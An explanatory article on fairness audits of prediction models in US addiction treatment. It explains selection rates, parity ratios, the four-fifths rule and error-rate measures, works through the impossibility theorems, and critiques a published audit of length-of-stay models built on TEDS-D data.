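# Fairness audits of prediction models in addiction treatment: selection rates, parity ratios and the risks to patients

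## What do prediction models do in addiction treatment, and for whom?

Prediction models in addiction treatment estimate what will happen to a patient, such as how long they will stay in treatment or whether they will relapse. Researchers build them by fitting an algorithm to the records of past patients whose outcomes they know. A fairness audit compares a model's predictions and mistakes across groups of patients, who are usually grouped by race, income, insurance or housing. Whether a difference between groups is unfair depends on what caused it and on what clinicians do with the prediction.

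### Patients, treatment and payment

A substance use disorder is a diagnosed pattern of alcohol or drug use that continues despite harm. Opioid use disorder is the form that involves opioids such as heroin, fentanyl or prescription painkillers. The US Substance Abuse and Mental Health Services Administration (SAMHSA, 2026) estimated from a survey of more than 60,000 people that 44.6 million Americans aged 12 or older had a substance use disorder in 2025, including 4.0 million with opioid use disorder. The agency counted 47.2 million people as needing treatment, of whom 16.0 percent received any.

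Doctors treat opioid use disorder with three medications. Methadone and buprenorphine are themselves opioids, and they relieve withdrawal and craving. Naltrexone blocks the effect of other opioids. *Receipt of Buprenorphine and Naltrexone for Opioid Use Disorder* (Khatri, Lopez and colleagues, 2025) reports that all three reduce opioid use and deaths, with the strongest evidence for methadone and buprenorphine. Patients can get methadone only from closely regulated opioid treatment programs, while general health care settings commonly prescribe buprenorphine and naltrexone. In 2025 only 15.7 percent of people with opioid use disorder received any medication for it. Many who start soon stop. *Variation in the quality of opioid use disorder treatment* reports that, among Medicaid patients in 25 states in 2019, 29.2 percent of those who began medication stayed on it for at least 180 days. This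 is one reason so many models try to predict who will stay.

SAMHSA's *Treatment Episode Data Set Discharges (TEDS-D), 2023* (2025) lists eight treatment settings, which fall into three levels of care. Detoxification is supervised withdrawal, usually around the clock in a hospital or a residential unit. Residential patients live at the facility, typically for 30 days or fewer in short-term programs and longer in long-term ones. Outpatients live at home and come in for sessions; an intensive outpatient program takes at least two hours a day on three or more days a week. Of the treatment episodes that ended in 2023, 66 percent had begun in outpatient care, 19 percent in residential care and 15 percent in detoxification.

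Medicaid, the public insurance for people with low incomes, is the largest single payer of addiction treatment in the United States (Samples, Cook and colleagues, 2026, *Timely Receipt of New Medication Treatment After Acute Care Encounters*). Medicare covers people aged 65 or older and some younger people with disabilities. Other patients have private insurance, often through an employer, or pay for treatment themselves. Government grants cover some patients, and some facilities treat people free of charge.

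### What the models predict, and what a flag can do

A prediction affects a patient only through the decision that follows it, and the same flag on a patient's file can lead to help or restriction. The table below lists possible uses, which clinics may or may not have adopted.

| Predicted outcome | A helpful response | A restrictive response |
|---|---|---|
| Length of stay | Planning a longer stay, or asking the insurer early for more days | Giving a scarce place to someone with a longer predicted stay |
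| Dropout | Phone calls, transport, an earlier appointment | Refusing readmission, or allowing fewer doses at home |
| Relapse | More counseling, or a move to residential care | More drug tests, with penalties for a positive result |
| Opioid misuse | An offer of assessment and treatment | Refusing or cutting opioids for pain |
| Overdose | A supply of the antidote naloxone, a fast start on medication | Closer monitoring and shorter prescriptions |

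Developers usually intend their predictions to be used to help patients. *Analyzing Dropout in Alcohol Recovery Programs* used the records of 39,030 outpatients in a public treatment network and aimed to predict dropout so that services could design better retention strategies for people at higher risk. *Development and validation of machine-learning algorithms predicting retention, overdoses, and all-cause mortality* used data on 56,547 episodes in which US veterans started buprenorphine. The best model for staying on the drug reached an AUC of 0.72, and the best for any overdose reached 0.77. The AUC (area under the curve) is the chance that a model gives a higher score to a random patient who has the outcome than to a random patient who does not; guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. These models therefore rank patients better than chance, but they still put many pairs of patients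 in the wrong order.

Even the predicted outcome varies between studies. The systematic review *Craving for a Robust Methodology* found that some studies counted patients as adherent if they completed a program, while one required only that they attend three or more sessions.

Restricting opioids in response to a misuse flag calls for particular care, because doctors already give opioids unequally. *Inequities in Opioid Administration by Race and Ethnicity for Hospitalized Patients* reports that Black patients at one academic medical center received 19.3 fewer morphine milligram equivalents (a common unit for opioid doses) a day than White patients, and Latino patients received 13.4 fewer. These figures are statistically adjusted and exclude patients on methadone or buprenorphine. No model contributed to these differences, but a misuse flag would be used on wards where such differences already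 exist.

### From a record to a decision

Denise, an invented patient, is 34 and uses fentanyl. She enters an outpatient program, has Medicaid and no job, sleeps in a shelter and has been in treatment twice before. A clerk types these facts into her record. A model turns them into numbers and produces a score of 0.38 for the outcome "stays more than 30 days". If the scores are accurate on average, about 38 of every 100 patients with that score will stay that long.

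The clinic has chosen a threshold of 0.50. Denise's score is below it, so the model's output is "will not stay". With a threshold of 0.35, it would have been "will stay". One clinic might respond by assigning a support worker to ring her every week and help her look for housing, while another, short of places, might admit someone with a score of 0.60 instead of her.

Once the 30 days are over, the clinic can check the prediction. A confusion matrix sorts all patients into four cells, by what the model predicted and what then happened. Here it is for 1,000 invented patients:

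| | Stayed more than 30 days | Left within 30 days |
|---|---|---|
| Predicted to stay | 300 true positives | 120 false positives |
| Predicted to leave | 100 false negatives | 480 true negatives |

The rates that auditors use all come from these cells:

- The base rate is the share who really stayed: (300 + 100) / 1,000 = 40 percent.
- The selection rate is the share whom the model predicted to stay, rightly or wrongly: (300 + 120) / 1,000 = 42 percent. Dividing one group's selection rate by the highest group's gives a parity ratio.
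- The true positive rate looks only at patients who stayed: 300 / 400 = 75 percent. The other 25 percent are the false negative rate.
- The false positive rate looks only at patients who left: 120 / 600 = 20 percent.
- The positive predictive value looks only at positive predictions: 300 / 420 = 71 percent.

If Denise would in fact have stayed, she is one of the 100 false negatives. Because of the mistake, the first clinic makes some phone calls she didn't need, while at the second she loses the place. The words "positive" and "negative" depend on how the developer framed the outcome and imply no judgment. If the model had been built to predict dropout, the same mistake would be a false positive.

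### The national file of treatment episodes

The Treatment Episode Data Set is the only national source of records on admissions to and discharges from addiction treatment. Each row of its discharge file, TEDS-D, describes one treatment episode and includes the patient's age band, sex, race, education, work, housing and recent arrests, along with the substances used, setting, referral source, reason for discharge and length of stay. The file records stays of up to 30 days in exact days and longer stays only in bands. The 2023 file has 1,474,025 episodes, of which about 43 percent lasted more than 30 days and 20 percent lasted a single day.

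Each row is a treatment episode, so someone who enters treatment four times in a year can appear four times, and researchers cannot link those rows in the public file. Patients who return often therefore count more in any average. When a researcher splits the file at random into training and test sets, the same person may be in both, which can make the model seem to perform better than it does.

Many patients are missing from the data. States collect the data mainly from facilities that receive public money, and some report only patients whose treatment was publicly funded. The file generally leaves out Department of Veterans Affairs, military and federal prison facilities, emergency departments, and most privately funded clinics. Delaware, Montana and West Virginia sent too little data for 2023. North Carolina, Arizona and New York supplied 38 percent of that year's rows, while California,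 the most populous state, supplied 7 percent. SAMHSA warns in its *TEDS Frequently Asked Questions* that the data do not represent national demand for treatment.

The rows are also missing data, most often in fields that a fairness audit needs. The main payer is missing from 56.5 percent of the 2023 rows, health insurance from 46.1 percent, source of income from 38.5 percent and housing at admission from 16.4 percent. Race is missing from only 4.8 percent. States are not required to report payer or insurance.

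### Unequal care before any model

A model fitted to past records picks up their patterns, including those produced by unequal care. Khatri and colleagues examined insurance claims for 176,997 opioid-related events, mostly overdoses, from 2017 to 2022. White patients received buprenorphine within 180 days after 23.2 percent of events, Hispanic patients after 14.1 percent and Black patients after 12.3 percent. After adjustment for age, sex, insurance, state, type of event and other factors, the rates were closer, at 20.5, 16.2 and 17.1 percent, respectively.

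The differences by payer depend on the medication. Patients with Medicaid received buprenorphine more often than those with commercial insurance (20.5 percent compared with 13.1 percent, before adjustment), but their adjusted odds of receiving naltrexone were less than half those of commercially insured patients.

Khatri and colleagues did not count methadone, so a group that relied more on methadone would look worse served than it was. Samples and colleagues counted all three medications in Medicaid claims from 2014 to 2019 and still found a gap. Medication followed within six months for 28.8 percent of overdoses among White patients, 21.4 percent among Hispanic patients and 19.5 percent among Black patients. Among people who had taken none of these medications in the six months before the overdose, Black patients started one at a rate 26 percent lower than White patients after adjustment.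 Racial gaps also seem to depend on why a patient came to the emergency department. In *Racial, ethnic, and sex disparities in buprenorphine treatment from emergency departments*, Chhabra, Smith and colleagues found that some gaps disappeared among patients who came in for opioid withdrawal but persisted among those who had overdosed.

Two teams have used machine learning to search for disparities in the care itself. Both used a method called virtual twins. First, a random forest (an algorithm that combines many decision trees) estimates the probability of an outcome from a patient's record. The researchers then run every record through the forest twice, changing only the field for the group in question, and take the difference:

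Zᵢ = P(Yᵢ = 1 | Dᵢ = 1, Xᵢ) − P(Yᵢ = 1 | Dᵢ = 0, Xᵢ)

Y is the outcome, D is the group and X is everything else in the record of patient i. Finally, a single decision tree fitted to these differences shows which kinds of patients have the largest ones.

*Use of machine learning to examine disparities in completion* (Baird, Cheng and Xia, 2022) analyses treatment completion in TEDS-D data for 2017 to 2019. The largest gap was between patients with and without a mental disorder alongside the addiction. In outpatient care, those without one were 4.8 percentage points more likely to complete treatment, and 10 points more likely in one subgroup. Patients with income from a job were up to 4.3 points more likely to complete treatment. The largest advantage for White non-Hispanic patients in any sizeable subgroup was 2.7 points, in long-term residential care.

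The finding on race is fragile. The main analysis counted transfers to another program as failures, and transfers made up 29 percent of discharges. When Baird and colleagues counted only dropouts and expulsions as failures, they found a gap of 1.1 points in favor of minority patients in a subgroup that made up 49 percent of the sample. Black patients also completed treatment more often than White patients in the raw counts (36 versus 33 percent). The sample is unusual. It includes 13.3 percent of the discharges in those years, and only 15 of its 649,479 episodes involved alcohol alone, a category that accounts for 15.7 percent of the 2023 file. The twins have the same length of stay and drug use at discharge, so the method misses any disparity that arises through either.

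*Using machine learning to advance disparities research* (Kong, Zhou and colleagues, 2021) examined access to treatment, measured by who waited a day or more for it. The data were 941,286 admissions for opioid problems between 2015 and 2017 from TEDS-A, the admissions counterpart of TEDS-D. In the two states with the most records, Black patients waited less often overall than White patients (12.8 against 16.7 percent in California, and 10.0 against 13.2 percent in Maryland). But the method also found subgroups in which Black patients waited more often. Among Maryland patients who used drugs at least sometimes, had been in treatment before and were to receive medication, 18.3 percent of Black patients waited, against 11.6 percent of White patients. In a California subgroup the figures were 27.5 and 18.1 percent, though the figure for Black patients is based on 426 episodes, 117 of which involved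 a wait.

An average can therefore hide a disparity, or even suggest the opposite of what happens to some patients. The size of the subgroup gaps is less certain, because Kong and colleagues tested these gaps on data that included the records they had used to find them, and searching for the largest gap tends to overstate its size. The file also contains only people who were eventually admitted, so it leaves out anyone who gave up during the wait.

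## How are selection rates and parity ratios calculated, and when do they mislead?

A fairness audit can start by comparing selection rates, the share of each group for whom the model predicts the outcome. If a model predicts a long stay for 30 percent of homeless patients and 40 percent of patients with their own home, the parity ratio for homeless patients is their rate divided by the higher one, 30 / 40 = 0.75. To get one figure for a whole variable, such as housing or race, auditors divide the lowest group's rate by the highest. *Fairness in Machine Learning*, part of the guide to the fairness audit software package Fairlearn, lists this figure as the demographic parity ratio. A ratio of 1 means the model selects every group at the same rate, which is called demographic parity or statistical parity.

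Under the four-fifths rule, which US agencies wrote for hiring, a ratio below 0.80 is a sign of possible adverse impact. Kursuncu, Baird and Xia (2024), in *Fairness in Computational Innovations*, applied the rule to models that predict how long patients stay in addiction treatment. *Limitations of the “Four-Fifths Rule” and Statistical Parity Tests for Measuring Fairness* describes the rule as a crude test that often flags harmless practices and misses ones that deserve scrutiny. Kursuncu and colleagues calculated their ratios with the Fairlearn package. In its section on the rule, a later page of the package's guide, *Common fairness metrics*, warns of a "very common misuse".

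Neither the selection rate nor the parity ratio depends on what happens to patients after admission, so an auditor can calculate both on the day of admission, before anyone knows which predictions were right. Most of the ways the ratio can mislead also come from leaving out these outcomes.

### What goes into a selection rate

Positive predictions come from two sources. Some patients have the outcome, and the model flags a share of them equal to the true positive rate. The others do not have it, and the model flags a share of them equal to the false positive rate. Weighting each share by the size of its part of the group gives

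selection rate = base rate × true positive rate + (1 − base rate) × false positive rate

For the 1,000 invented patients in the earlier confusion matrix, the selection rate is 0.40 × 0.75 + 0.60 × 0.20 = 0.42, as before.

Two groups can have different selection rates for three reasons: the outcome is more common in one group, the model detects more of the true cases in that group, or it produces more false alarms there. The parity ratio combines all three effects into one number.

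A model that never makes a mistake has a true positive rate of 1 and a false positive rate of 0. Its selection rate in each group equals that group's base rate, so its parity ratio is the ratio of the two groups' base rates. If the outcome is less than four-fifths as common in one group as in the other, a perfect model fails the four-fifths rule.

Wang, Vivas-Valencia and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Fairness in Machine Learning Models for Predicting Treatment Retention*, used 366,825 outpatient episodes from TEDS-D in which adults received medication for opioid use disorder. Treatment lasted more than 180 days in 8,720 of the 28,144 episodes of homeless patients (31.0 percent) and in 114,551 of the 286,702 episodes of patients who lived independently (40.0 percent). A flawless model would therefore have a parity ratio of 31.0 / 40.0 = 0.78 and fail the parity test. The table gives the same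 calculation for other groups in the cohort. Its last column shows the ratio for a flawless model that instead predicts stays of 180 days or less.

| Groups compared | Share staying over 180 days | Ratio for "stays" | Ratio for "leaves" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Homeless and living independently | 31.0% and 40.0% | 0.78 | 0.87 |
| White and Black | 37.8% and 43.1% | 0.88 | 0.92 |
| Aged 18 to 24 and aged 55 or over | 34.6% and 50.1% | 0.69 | 0.76 |
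| South and West of the US | 24.8% and 46.3% | 0.54 | 0.72 |

A ratio of 0.78 still reflects a real difference in how long homeless and housed patients stayed in treatment, and a clinic should want to know why. But the ratio alone cannot show that the model added to that difference.

A less accurate model can have a better parity ratio. Suppose a model has the error rates of the confusion matrix, with a true positive rate of 75 percent and a false positive rate of 20 percent, for both homeless and housed patients. It selects 37 percent of the homeless patients (0.31 × 0.75 + 0.69 × 0.20) and 42 percent of the housed ones. The ratio is 0.88, so this model passes the test that the flawless model failed. Equal error rates bring the two groups' selection rates closer together, and selecting every patient with a 50 percent chance would give a ratio of 1.

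Unequal error rates between groups can push selection rates further apart than the actual outcome rates. Wang and colleagues also predicted premature discontinuation, which they defined by the recorded reason for discharge, mainly dropping out or losing contact with the program. Of White patients' episodes, 53.0 percent ended this way, compared with 60.2 percent of Black patients' episodes, so a model that made no errors would have a parity ratio of 0.88. The error rates of their most accurate model imply selection rates of about 44 percent for White patients and 70 percent for Black patients, a ratio of 0.62, so the model exaggerates the difference in the data. If auditors report both ratios, readers can see how much of the gap was already there.

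The formula also gives a quick check on published figures. Subtracting the base rate from both sides leaves

selection rate − base rate = (false positives − false negatives) / all patients

so the selection rate can never differ from the base rate by more than the model's total share of errors. Kursuncu and colleagues report that 33 percent of residential episodes lasted more than 30 days and that their two best models classified 81 percent of episodes correctly. The selection rate could then be at most 33 + 19 = 52 percent, but they report 57 percent for one model and 61 percent for the other. These figures cannot all describe the same set of patients. The researchers trained the models on data that they had rebalanced to contain equal numbers of long and short stays, and some of the published figures may come from that data. The paper also explains the selection rate in two incompatible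 ways, once as predicted positives divided by actual positives and once, in an appendix, as predicted positives divided by all patients. Until someone resolves the discrepancy, its parity ratios are best read as rough indications.

### Choices that change the ratio

In *The four-fifths rule is not disparate impact*, a critique of the rule's use in computer science, Watkins, McKenna and Chen (2022) point out that swapping the "yes" and "no" outcomes changes the ratio. Suppose a model predicts an overdose for 5 percent of one group and 10 percent of another. The ratio is 0.50, far below the cut-off of 0.80. If the same predictions are reported as the share of patients not predicted to overdose, the rates are 95 and 90 percent, and the ratio is 0.95. The difference is 5 percentage points either way, which is one reason to report differences alongside ratios.

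Whether a model predicts staying or leaving changes the audit result for the homeless patients in the table. A model that perfectly predicts who stays has a parity ratio of 0.78 and fails the four-fifths rule, while one that perfectly predicts who leaves has a ratio of 0.87 and passes. The group with the lower selection rate also changes, because homeless patients are less likely to stay. In hiring, where the rule was first used, everyone agrees that getting the job is the good outcome. In addiction treatment, a clinic may respond to a prediction of dropout by phoning the patient or by withdrawing take-home doses, so auditors have to establish how a positive prediction affects patients before they can tell which group a low rate disadvantages.

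The parity ratio also depends on the comparison group. The original rule compares each group with the one that has the highest selection rate, but Watkins and colleagues show that the version common in computer science compares a minority with the majority group. One of Kursuncu and colleagues' outpatient models had a selection rate of 0.52 for Black patients, 0.59 for White patients and 0.81 for patients whose race was unknown. The ratio for Black patients compared with White patients is 0.87, which passes. Compared with the highest-rate group, the ratios are 0.64 for Black patients and 0.73 for White patients, and both fail. That group is defined by missing race data, not by social advantage, so it is a poor benchmark.

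A small group can also become the benchmark if it has the highest rate. The regional comparison in the table leaves out the US territories, which supplied only 154 episodes in Wang and colleagues' cohort. Because 91 of those episodes lasted more than 180 days, including the territories would give them the highest rate and lower the flawless model's ratio for the South from 0.54 to 0.42. A variable with more categories is more likely to have one with an extreme rate, so comparing the ratio for ten racial categories with the ratio for two sexes is misleading.

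Finally, the ratio depends on the threshold. Suppose there are two groups of 100 patients. In the first, 10 patients have scores above 0.80 and another 40 have scores between 0.50 and 0.80. In the second, the numbers are 5 and 40. With a threshold of 0.50, the model selects 50 and 45 patients, a ratio of 0.90. With a threshold of 0.80, it selects 10 and 5, a ratio of 0.50. A clinic that can help only a few patients will use a high threshold, where small differences between groups produce low ratios. An audit at one threshold is therefore weak evidence of how the model selects patients at another.

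### Measures that use the outcome

Other measures compare the predictions with recorded outcomes. In the table, Y is the recorded outcome, Ŷ the model's prediction, S its score and A the patient's group. The vertical bar means "among patients with".

| Condition | What must be the same in every group | In symbols |
|---|---|---|
| Equal true positive rates | Of patients with the outcome, the share whom the model flags | P(Ŷ = 1 \| Y = 1, A) |
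| Equal false positive rates | Of patients without the outcome, the share whom the model flags | P(Ŷ = 1 \| Y = 0, A) |
| Equalized odds | Both of the rates above | P(Ŷ = 1 \| Y = y, A) for y = 0 and y = 1 |
| Predictive parity | Of patients whom the model flags, the share with the outcome | P(Y = 1 \| Ŷ = 1, A) |
| Calibration | Of patients with a given score, the share with the outcome | P(Y = 1 \| S = s, A) for every score s |

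In *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016) introduced the term "equalized odds" and called equal true positive rates "equal opportunity". Wang and colleagues call equal false positive rates "predictive equality".

No real model meets these conditions exactly, so auditors report how far it falls short. Wang and colleagues divide the lowest true positive rate by the highest, and do the same for false positive rates. The ideal ratio is 1 in both cases. They also use the equalized odds difference, which is the gap between the highest and lowest true positive rates or the same gap for false positive rates, whichever is larger. Its ideal value is 0. For example, if the true positive rates are 0.75 and 0.65 and the false positive rates are 0.20 and 0.35, the gaps are 0.10 and 0.15, so the equalized odds difference is 0.15.

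Unlike the parity ratio, the equalized odds difference stays the same when the developer reverses the outcome, for example by predicting "will leave" instead of "will stay". Reversal turns false positives into false negatives, so the gaps in true and false positive rates swap places, but the size of the larger gap doesn't change. An audit that reports only true positive rates can give a different result after reversal, because equal true positive rates for "will stay" are equivalent to equal false positive rates for "will leave". Readers who compare two audits therefore need to check how each one defined the outcome.

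Calibration concerns the score itself, before anyone applies a threshold. If 38 of every 100 homeless patients with a score of 0.38 will stay, the same should be true of housed patients with that score. The definition in the table requires only that groups match in this way. A stricter version, calibration within groups, also requires the score to equal the true probability.

Calibrated scores can still violate predictive parity. Suppose every homeless patient above the threshold has a score of 0.60, while half of the housed patients above it score 0.60 and the other half score 0.80. If the scores are calibrated in both groups, 60 percent of the selected homeless patients and 70 percent of the selected housed patients will have the outcome. The rates differ because the selected housed patients have higher scores on average, even though a given score corresponds to the same risk in both groups.

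### Why the measures conflict

A model generally cannot meet all of these conditions when base rates differ between groups, as several teams proved independently in 2016 and 2017. A dispute over COMPAS, a tool that US courts use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend, prompted the work. The news organization ProPublica had found that, among defendants who did not reoffend, Black defendants were nearly twice as likely as White defendants to get a high-risk rating. The developer answered that a high-risk rating was equally accurate for both groups, and both sides' numbers were correct.

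Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, showed how the two findings fit together. The derivation takes only a few lines. In a group with base rate p,

- true positives make up a share p × TPR of all patients, where TPR is the true positive rate
- false positives make up a share (1 − p) × FPR, where FPR is the false positive rate.

With PPV for the positive predictive value, the ratio of wrong to correct positive predictions is (1 − PPV) / PPV. Setting the two expressions for that ratio equal gives

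(1 − p) × FPR / (p × TPR) = (1 − PPV) / PPV

and solving for the false positive rate gives

FPR = p / (1 − p) × (1 − PPV) / PPV × TPR

Chouldechova writes the last term as 1 minus the false negative rate, which is the same thing. The formula holds for the earlier confusion matrix: 0.40 / 0.60 × 120 / 300 × 0.75 = 0.20.

Suppose two groups have the same predictive value and the same true positive rate. The last two factors are then equal, and only p / (1 − p) can differ. If the base rates differ, the false positive rates must differ too, unless the model's positive predictions are all correct or all wrong.

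The discontinuation figures show how large the effect can be. Base rates were 53.0 percent for White patients and 60.2 percent for Black patients. Suppose a model had a predictive value of 0.65 and a true positive rate of 0.70 in both groups. Its false positive rates would have to be

- White patients: 0.530 / 0.470 × 0.35 / 0.65 × 0.70 = 0.43
- Black patients: 0.602 / 0.398 × 0.35 / 0.65 × 0.70 = 0.57

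A 7-point gap in base rates produces a 14-point gap in false alarm rates. Among patients who would not have dropped out, the model would wrongly flag 43% of White patients and 57% of Black patients, even though a flag was equally reliable in both groups.

Wang and colleagues' most accurate model nearly meets predictive parity, since its error rates imply a predictive value of about 0.68 for both White and Black patients. But its false positive rate is 0.30 for White patients and 0.57 for Black patients. The base rates explain only part of that gap. The model also has a higher true positive rate for Black patients, 0.79 against 0.56, because it flags them much more readily. The identity means the measures cannot all be equal, but it does not require a gap this wide.

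Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a related theorem for scores. They considered three conditions:

1. The scores are calibrated within each group.
2. Patients who have the outcome get the same average score in both groups.
3. Patients who do not have the outcome get the same average score in both groups.

The theorem states that all three can hold only if the two groups have equal base rates or the model predicts perfectly. The argument starts from calibration. If scores are true probabilities, they add up to the number of patients who have the outcome, so the average score in a group equals its base rate p. Let y be the average score of patients with the outcome and x the average score of those without it. Then

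p × y + (1 − p) × x = p, and therefore x = p / (1 − p) × (1 − y)

The second and third conditions require x and y to be the same in both groups. If p differs between the groups, this is possible only when y = 1 and x = 0, which is perfect prediction. With the base rates above, if patients who drop out have an average score of 0.70 in both groups, those who do not must average 0.34 among White patients and 0.45 among Black patients.

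Kleinberg and colleagues also proved that a score can nearly meet all three conditions only if base rates are nearly equal or prediction is nearly perfect. Neither holds for treatment retention, where the best published models are only moderately accurate. The theorem holds however the scores are produced, so it also applies to a counselor who estimates each patient's chances by hand.

Equal selection rates can also conflict with calibration. A calibrated model gives each group an average score equal to its base rate, so groups with different base rates have different average scores. A clinic can still equalise selection rates, for example by using a different cut-off for each group, but it would then treat some patients with the same score differently.

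Some models are still fairer than others, despite these theorems. Developers can achieve equalized odds if they give up calibration, and Hardt and colleagues describe how to do this by adjusting the thresholds for each group. A more accurate model can also reduce errors in every group. But the theorems mean that someone has to choose which kind of equality matters most, and that a critic can always find a measure on which an imperfect model looks biased.

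### Should selection rates be equal?

Hardt and colleagues object to demographic parity partly because it allows careless predictions for one group. For example, two groups of 100 patients might each include 40 who will stay in treatment. A model could select exactly those 40 in the first group but select 40 at random in the second, of whom about 16 will stay. Both selection rates are 40%, so the parity ratio is 1, even though the predictions for the second group are no better than chance. Hardt and colleagues note that this can arise naturally when a model is trained on few records from a group.

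They also object that demographic parity rules out a perfect predictor whenever base rates differ between groups. Kleinberg and colleagues write that in many uses of risk scores statistical parity is "neither feasible nor desirable". Chouldechova accepts parity for employment and admissions, where law or policy may call for equal proportions, but finds it hard to justify for predictions of reoffending.

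In medicine, this objection is about need. If 60.2 percent of Black patients and 53.0 percent of White patients will drop out, and the clinic phones everyone it expects to drop out, phoning the same share of each group works against the group at higher risk. A clinic that phones 55 percent of each group will miss at least 5 of every 100 Black patients, all of whom will drop out, and will call at least 2 of every 100 White patients unnecessarily, because they would have stayed anyway.

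The case for equal selection rates starts with the label, because a stay of more than 180 days records what happened to a patient under the conditions of the time, not necessarily what the patient needed or could have managed with support. Wang and colleagues cite research that links early discontinuation to a shortage of providers, lack of insurance and trouble with transport. If homeless patients left early because they couldn't get to the clinic, the 31.0 percent measures a failure of access. Even a perfectly accurate model would reproduce that failure in its predictions. If a clinic then gave its places to patients with long predicted stays, homeless patients would lose places because earlier homeless patients had lacked transport.

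Comparing error rates would not reveal the problem, because true and false positive rates are calculated as if the label were correct, and the flawless model scores perfectly on both. Comparing selection rates would at least show the gap. Kursuncu and colleagues draw on theories of distributive justice, which concern how a society should share its resources, and list equal allocation as one of three aims for a medical model, alongside equal health outcomes and equal performance. They chose length of stay because longer treatment tends to go with better results, so they regard a prediction of a long stay as close to a benefit.

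They also accept that patients with different medical needs may use different amounts of care. But their parity ratios do not adjust for need, so a raw ratio of 0.78 does not show whether homeless patients were shut out or needed a different kind of treatment. The two sides disagree mainly about what the base rates mean, which no formula in this section can settle. Hardt and colleagues prove a version of this limit for their own measure, showing that two situations with quite different causes, and different intuitive verdicts on fairness, can produce identical tables of groups, predictions and outcomes.

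Chouldechova notes that all of these conditions can be checked among people who share other characteristics. As a compromise, an auditor could compare selection rates between homeless and housed patients who use the same drug equally often and have been in treatment the same number of times. If the gap disappears, differences in those characteristics account for it. But the adjustment can hide part of the disparity if homeless patients have been in treatment more often because earlier programs discharged them too soon.

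Equal selection is therefore most defensible when a positive prediction leads to something scarce and valuable, and there is evidence that the label reflects past access. When the label comes close to measuring real need, as overdose does, requiring equal selection rates would divert help from the patients who need it most.

### Matching the measure to the flag

For other uses, the choice of measure follows from the mistake that would hurt a patient.

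| What the clinic does | The harmful mistake | What to compare between groups |
|---|---|---|
| Phones patients whom the model expects to drop out | A false negative: a patient drops out without a call | True positive rates |
| Cuts take-home doses for patients whom the model expects to drop out | A false positive: a patient who was doing well loses doses | False positive rates |
| Gives scarce places to patients whom the model expects to stay | A false negative: a patient who would have stayed loses the place | True positive rates, plus selection rates if the label may reflect past access |
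| Shows clinicians the score and lets them decide | A score that overstates or understates the risk in one group | Calibration |

With a helpful flag, equal true positive rates mean that patients who need help are equally likely to get it, whatever their group. False positives matter less but still cause problems. Wang and colleagues mention unnecessary interventions, wasted resources and negative perceptions of the patient. A clinic with time for only 50 calls a week also cannot make many of them to people who would have stayed in treatment anyway.

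Chouldechova shows that if a restrictive flag imposes the same extra penalty on everyone rated high-risk, the average penalty for people who did nothing to deserve it differs between two groups by the size of the penalty times the difference in false positive rates. Suppose a clinic takes away five take-home doses a week from every patient it flags, with the false positive rates of 0.43 for White patients and 0.57 for Black patients derived above. Among patients who would not have dropped out, White patients lose an average of 2.2 doses a week and Black patients lose 2.8.

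A single model can therefore favor a group in one use and harm it in another. The most accurate discontinuation model in Wang and colleagues' study missed 44 percent of the White patients who dropped out and 21 percent of the Black patients who did. If clinics phoned the patients the model flagged, Black patients who would drop out would be more likely to get a call than White patients who would drop out. If clinics took away flagged patients' take-home doses, the model would wrongly penalize 57 percent of the Black patients who did not drop out, compared with 30 percent of the White patients.

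## What did an audit of length-of-stay models find by race, income, insurance and housing?

Kursuncu and colleagues trained models to predict whether a patient's stay in addiction treatment would be long or short, then compared the models' selection rates across 13 variables, including race, income, insurance and housing. Nearly all the comparisons failed the four-fifths rule. The researchers concluded that clinics using such models might discharge some patients too early, including Alaska Natives and people who pay for their own treatment. Their tables support some of this but contradict other parts of the discussion, and a few of the figures cannot all be correct. The paper is a preprint from December 2024 and does not appear to have been published in a journal.

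### How the audit worked

The data came from the 2019 edition of TEDS-D, which has 1,722,503 treatment episodes. Kursuncu and colleagues chose that year to avoid the pandemic's disruption. They excluded round-the-clock detoxification, which by their count left 305,450 residential and 1,048,575 outpatient episodes.

The positive outcome was a long stay, defined as more than 30 days in residential care or more than 90 days in outpatient care. The researchers took these cut-offs from earlier studies and from a treatment provider they worked with. Stays were long in 33.0 percent of residential episodes and 35.7 percent of outpatient episodes.

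The researchers chose the predictors by running four selection algorithms over the file's columns and keeping each column that at least three algorithms picked. The 28 predictors include race, state, diagnosis, source of income, health insurance and main payer. The researchers treated a missing answer as its own category, so the audit has a "race unknown" group as well as a "White" group.

The researchers trained four kinds of model on 70 percent of the episodes and tested them on the rest. Random forest, LightGBM and XGBoost all combine decision trees, but LightGBM and XGBoost build the trees in sequence, with each new tree correcting the errors of the earlier ones. TabNet is a neural network designed for data in tables. In residential care, the three tree-based models each classified 81 percent of episodes correctly, and TabNet 79 percent. In outpatient care, the random forest classified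 77 percent correctly, LightGBM 76, XGBoost 75 and TabNet 73. The researchers audited only LightGBM and the random forest.

The researchers used Fairlearn to calculate the parity ratio and the gaps in error rates for each variable, then examined individual groups within the variables that had the worst results.

The demographic variables were race, marital status and region. The audit did not cover age, sex or Hispanic ethnicity, which TEDS-D records separately from race. None of those three was among the 28 predictors, but a model without sex as an input can still treat men and women differently, because their values on other predictors differ.

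### The parity ratios

The table gives the ratios for race, income, insurance, payment and housing.

| Variable | Residential, LightGBM | Residential, random forest | Outpatient, LightGBM | Outpatient, random forest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Race | 0.27 | 0.19 | 0.36 | 0.43 |
| Income source | 0.62 | 0.61 | 0.73 | 0.81 |
| Health insurance | 0.75 | 0.78 | 0.58 | 0.64 |
| Payment source | 0.63 | 0.62 | 0.30 | 0.44 |
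| Living arrangement at discharge | 0.57 | 0.57 | 0.72 | 0.74 |

Only one of these 20 ratios reaches 0.80. Across all 13 variables, both models and both settings, 5 of 52 ratios do. The other four are for medication for opioid use disorder in residential care and marital status in outpatient care. Because so few ratios reach 0.80, that cut-off doesn't help much in deciding which differences deserve attention.

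Race stands out less than the table suggests, because the ratios for region are about the same, between 0.19 and 0.44. In outpatient care, the lowest ratios, 0.20 and 0.22, are for the substance a patient was using at discharge.

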